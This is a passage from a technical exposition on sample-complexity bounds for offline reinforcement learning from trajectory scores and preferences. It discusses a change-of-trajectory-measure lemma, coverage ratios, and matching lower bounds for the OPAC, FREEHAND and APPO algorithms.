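Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, challenged the belief itself. Let f be the error of a reward model on one step, and let f(τ) be the sum of these errors along a trajectory τ. Labels on whole trajectories can make f(τ) small on the recordings, but the learner needs it to be small on the trajectories of the target policy. Their *change of trajectory measure lemma* connects the two:

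average of f(τ)² under the target policy ≤ c × H³ × C_st × average of f(τ)² in the recordings

Here c includes a constant and logarithmic factors. The obvious inequality uses C_tr instead of c × H³ × C_st. In the 20-step task, where C_st is 2, H³ × C_st is 16,000 and C_tr is about a million. With 40 steps, H³ × C_st is 128,000 and C_tr is about a trillion.

The lemma is surprising because errors can cancel. A reward model might overrate the first half of a trajectory by 1 and underrate the second half by 1, and still predict its return exactly. If the target policy combined that first half with a different second half, the prediction could be wrong by 2.

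The proof shows that such cancellation cannot persist if the recordings come from a policy that depends only on the current state, where the state includes the step number. Under such a policy, the robot's behaviour after a given state does not depend on how it got there. Suppose the error before that state is +1 in half of the trajectories and −1 in the rest, and the error after it varies in the same way. Because the two errors are independent, they cancel in only half of the trajectories. In the other half, the total error is +2 or −2, and labels can reveal it.

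The argument is simplest when the total error is zero on every trajectory that the recording policy can produce. Any route into a state s can continue along any route out of it, so the error accumulated on the way to s must be the same for all routes. If p(s) is that error, a step from s to s′ must have an error of p(s′) − p(s). Along any trajectory of such steps, including combinations that no recording contains, these differences cancel except at the start and the end, where p is zero, so the total error is again zero. The only errors that cannot be detected from the labels are therefore harmless, like the bonus for entering a state and the matching deduction for leaving it that Skalse and colleagues described.

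With a finite number of labels, the total error is small but not zero. Jia and colleagues call a state good if the errors before and after it barely vary across the recordings, and bad otherwise. Trajectories through bad states often have large total errors, so bad states must be rare in the recordings. The target policy visits any state at most C_st times as often as it appears in the recordings, so the policy rarely reaches a bad state either. The proof applies the coverage ratio once per step and adds the results, which avoids the exponential growth that comes from multiplying ratios along a trajectory.

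### What the lemma gives for preferences

For preference labels, Jia and colleagues fit the reward by maximum likelihood and bound its average error on the return gap between any two policies:

average error ≤ c × H^1.5 × V × e^(2V) × √(C ln(M/δ) / N)

V is the largest possible return, and C is the larger of the two policies' state-action coverage ratios. If one policy is the target and the other has the highest predicted return, the same expression bounds the suboptimality. The theorem therefore applies to the two-step method that most experiments use, which fits the rewards and then runs an ordinary offline algorithm on them.

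Because the learned policy is one of the two, the recordings must cover it as well as the target. Nobody knows in advance which policy the algorithm will return, so a guarantee requires coverage of every policy it might return. This is consistent with the 2023 example of an option that won its only comparison, where coverage of that option worsens as comparisons between the other options accumulate. For numerical scores, Jia and colleagues show that with pessimism, the recordings need to cover only the target.

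The factor e^(2V) is also larger than the corresponding factor for FREEHAND. If V is 5, V × e^(2V) is about 110,000, whereas κ is 150, and the number of labels in each bound grows with the square of these figures. The new bound is a clear improvement when returns stay in a fixed range while tasks get longer. If returns grow with the horizon, the new bound removes one exponential factor but keeps another.

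Jia and colleagues call the exponential dependence on V a basic feature of the Bradley–Terry model. As with FREEHAND, however, this dependence describes a worst case, and labels on close pairs are more informative.

The lemma also helps little when the state contains the whole history. A language model's state is all the text so far, so the last state contains the entire trajectory, and state-action coverage is the same as trajectory coverage, as Jia and colleagues point out. The same applies to rewards that depend on earlier steps, such as the transformer reward used to train a robot to do a double backflip. Adding the history to the state makes the theory apply again, but it also turns state-action coverage into trajectory coverage.

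### How both theorems can be true

In the example with "ab" and "ba", state-action coverage is 2, yet no number of labels is enough. This does not contradict the lemma, because the two proofs make different assumptions about the recordings. Zhan and colleagues allow any distribution over trajectories, while Jia and colleagues require a policy that depends only on the current state. No such policy can produce only "ab" and "ba". The state at the second step is the same after a as after b, so the policy would have to remember its first action to choose the opposite one.

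Now suppose the recorded policy chooses a or b at random at each step, independently. Each action is still equally common at each step, so C_st is still 2, but two new trajectories appear:

| Trajectory | Share in the "ab, ba" data | Share with independent actions | Return if a earns 1 | Return if b earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 | 1/4 | 2 | 0 |
| ab | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| ba | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
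| bb | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 |

A person comparing "aa" with "bb" prefers "aa" with probability 0.88 under the first reward function and 0.12 under the second. If one of these is compared with a mixed trajectory instead, the person prefers the trajectory with more a's with probability 0.73 under the first function and 0.27 under the second. Five eighths of random pairs contain different numbers of a's and so help distinguish the two functions, which means a few dozen labels would usually be enough to identify the true one.

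The lemma's inequality can be checked on both datasets. Let f be the difference between the two reward functions, so that f is +1 for a and −1 for b. For the trajectory "aa", f(τ) is 2 and its square is 4. In the "ab, ba" data, f(τ) is always 0, so its average square is 0 and no finite multiple of that reaches 4. With independent actions, f(τ) is 2, 0, 0 or −2, and its average square is 2.

The second lower bound of Zhan and colleagues, which depends on trajectory coverage, does not separate the two kinds of coverage either. In its proof, each recorded trajectory repeats a single action, a or b, at every step, and a fraction 1/C of the trajectories repeat a. For a target policy that always plays a, both C_st and C_tr equal C.

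The upper bound for FREEHAND also looks better in this light. Ren and Xie use a sharper form of the lemma, which they take from Yuan and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *Uni-RLHF*. It bounds the square of the average error, with a factor of only H × C_st. Applied to FREEHAND's own coverage measure, their version for return differences gives

C_r ≤ √(H × C_st / 2)

if rewards add up over steps, both trajectories in each pair come from the same state-dependent policy, and that policy is also the reference. In the 20-step task, this bound is √20, or about 4.5. The true value of C_r there is 3.2, whereas the 2023 estimate based on trajectory coverage was 1,024. For recordings of this kind, FREEHAND therefore never needed trajectory coverage, although its 2023 analysis gave no general way to see this.

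Real datasets do not always meet the condition. If one operator always plays "ab" and another always plays "ba", each follows a rule that depends only on the step number. But their combined data are exactly the kind on which the learner fails, because the first action reveals which operator is in control and so determines the second. The medium-replay datasets mix many stages of a robot's training, so the lemma does not apply to them directly.

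A mixture is less of a problem if one of its policies covers the target on its own, because the lemma then applies to that policy's recordings. If they make up a tenth of the collection, the average squared error on them is at most ten times the average over the whole collection, so the bound grows by a factor of ten.

Comparing shorter fragments would also distinguish the two reward functions in the two-step example. A person who compared only first steps would choose a over b 73% of the time under one and 27% under the other. The lower bound applies to comparisons of whole trajectories, whereas most robotics experiments compare fragments cut from different points in the recordings.

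### The price of one score per trajectory

The lemma shows that the number of recordings can grow as a power of the horizon instead of exponentially, but it does not determine the power. Ren and Xie determined it for numerical scores in June 2026. Like APPO, their algorithm, OPAC, alternates between fitting a pessimistic value function and making a small policy update. It also refits the reward function in every round, choosing rewards and values together so that they agree with the scores and with each other but give the current policy a low value.

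With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, OPAC needs a number of trajectories of order

H⁴ × C_st / ε²

to reach a suboptimality of ε, ignoring logarithms. Only the target policy needs coverage. The theorem assumes that the value network can represent a Bellman update under any candidate reward and policy, which is a demanding condition that the lemma itself does not require.

The matching lower bound uses a chain of H steps with two actions at each. The better action has a reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the worse one (1 − Δ)/2, and actions in the recorded data are chosen at random. Each trajectory gets a noisy score of H or 0, with probabilities set so that the average score equals the true return.

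Switching one action from worse to better raises the return by Δ, and so raises the probability of a score of H by only Δ/H. Detecting a change that small takes about (H/Δ)² trajectories. A learner that gets a fixed share of the actions wrong loses an amount proportional to H × Δ. For that loss to be about ε, Δ must be about ε/H, and the number of trajectories becomes about H⁴/ε². A task twice as long therefore needs 16 times as many trajectories for the same total loss, or four times as many if the allowed loss also doubles.

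This argument requires noisy scores. If every score exactly equalled the return, about H varied recordings would give enough linear equations to work out which action is better at each step. Ren and Xie prove the result for scores that are right on average but may vary as widely as the range of returns allows. Such scores are more like a record of success or failure than a careful measurement.

The bounds match in their dependence on the horizon and on ε. Ren and Xie say they also match in coverage, but the chain has a coverage ratio of 2 throughout, so the proof does not show how the required number of trajectories grows when coverage is worse.

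### What the extension to preferences leaves in its constants

For preference labels, Ren and Xie replace OPAC's fit to scores with the cross-entropy loss and keep the rest of OPAC unchanged. The number of labels needed stays similar only up to constants that come from the choice model, and the definitions in their appendix show that these constants depend strongly on the horizon.

The main one, α, appears in the bound as a factor of 1 + 1/α in the number of labels. If γ measures how sharply choices respond to differences in return, then

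1/α = 2 × (2 + e^(γH) + e^(−γH)) / γ²

With γ = 1, as in the standard Bradley–Terry formula, this is twice the inverse slope of the logistic curve at a gap of H. It equals about 300 for a horizon of 5, 44,000 for 10 and 970 million for 20. A second constant grows much more slowly. The number of preferences needed is therefore of order e^H × H⁴ × C_st / ε², and for long tasks e^H is far larger than H⁴.

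The exponential disappears if people respond to the average reward per step instead of the total. γ then shrinks in proportion to 1/H, and the largest possible gap leads to the same choice probability whatever the horizon. The γ² in the denominator adds a factor of H², so the number of labels grows with the sixth power of the horizon.

The guarantees for preferences now compare as follows, with V as the largest possible return and γ = 1:

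| Guarantee | Policies the recordings must cover | Growth of labels with coverage | Growth of labels with V |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREEHAND (Zhan and colleagues) | Target | C_r², at most C_tr | e^(2V) |
| APPO (Kang and Oh) | Target | C_tr² | e^(2V) |
| Best-fitting reward (Jia and colleagues) | Target and any policy the method may return | C_st | V² × e^(4V) |
| OPAC (Ren and Xie) | Target | C_st | e^V, with V = H |

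OPAC depends least on V because its analysis uses the inverse slope instead of its square. At V = 10, this lowers the factor from 485 million to 44,000. The exact number of preference labels that long tasks require is still unknown.

### When every step must succeed

State-action coverage is enough only because returns are sums. Ren and Xie also consider tasks in which a trajectory is worth 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. They use the same chain, but exactly one action succeeds at each step. The recorded actions are again random, so state-action coverage is still 2.

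A random trajectory gets all H actions right with probability 1/2^H, and every other trajectory scores 0. Until the recordings happen to include a success, they reveal only that certain sequences are wrong. Ren and Xie proved that with n recordings, the expected suboptimality is at least

¼ × (1 − 2n / 2^H)

for some choice of the successful actions. Getting below 1/8 takes at least 2^(H−2) trajectories, or about 262,000 for 20 steps.

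When two reward functions disagree about only one step of the chain and the score is the sum of the rewards, their scores differ by 1 on every trajectory. If the score instead depends on every step succeeding, their scores differ on only two of the 2^H trajectories, where H is the number of steps. With 20 steps, that is about one trajectory in 524,000.

Preferences based only on final success would face the same difficulty, because almost every pair would contain two failures. A person who watches the attempts can do better by preferring the one that got further, in effect judging them by a sum of partial successes. The share of successes in the recordings also matters. About half of the banana attempts succeeded, whereas the lower bound describes recordings in which success is exponentially rare.
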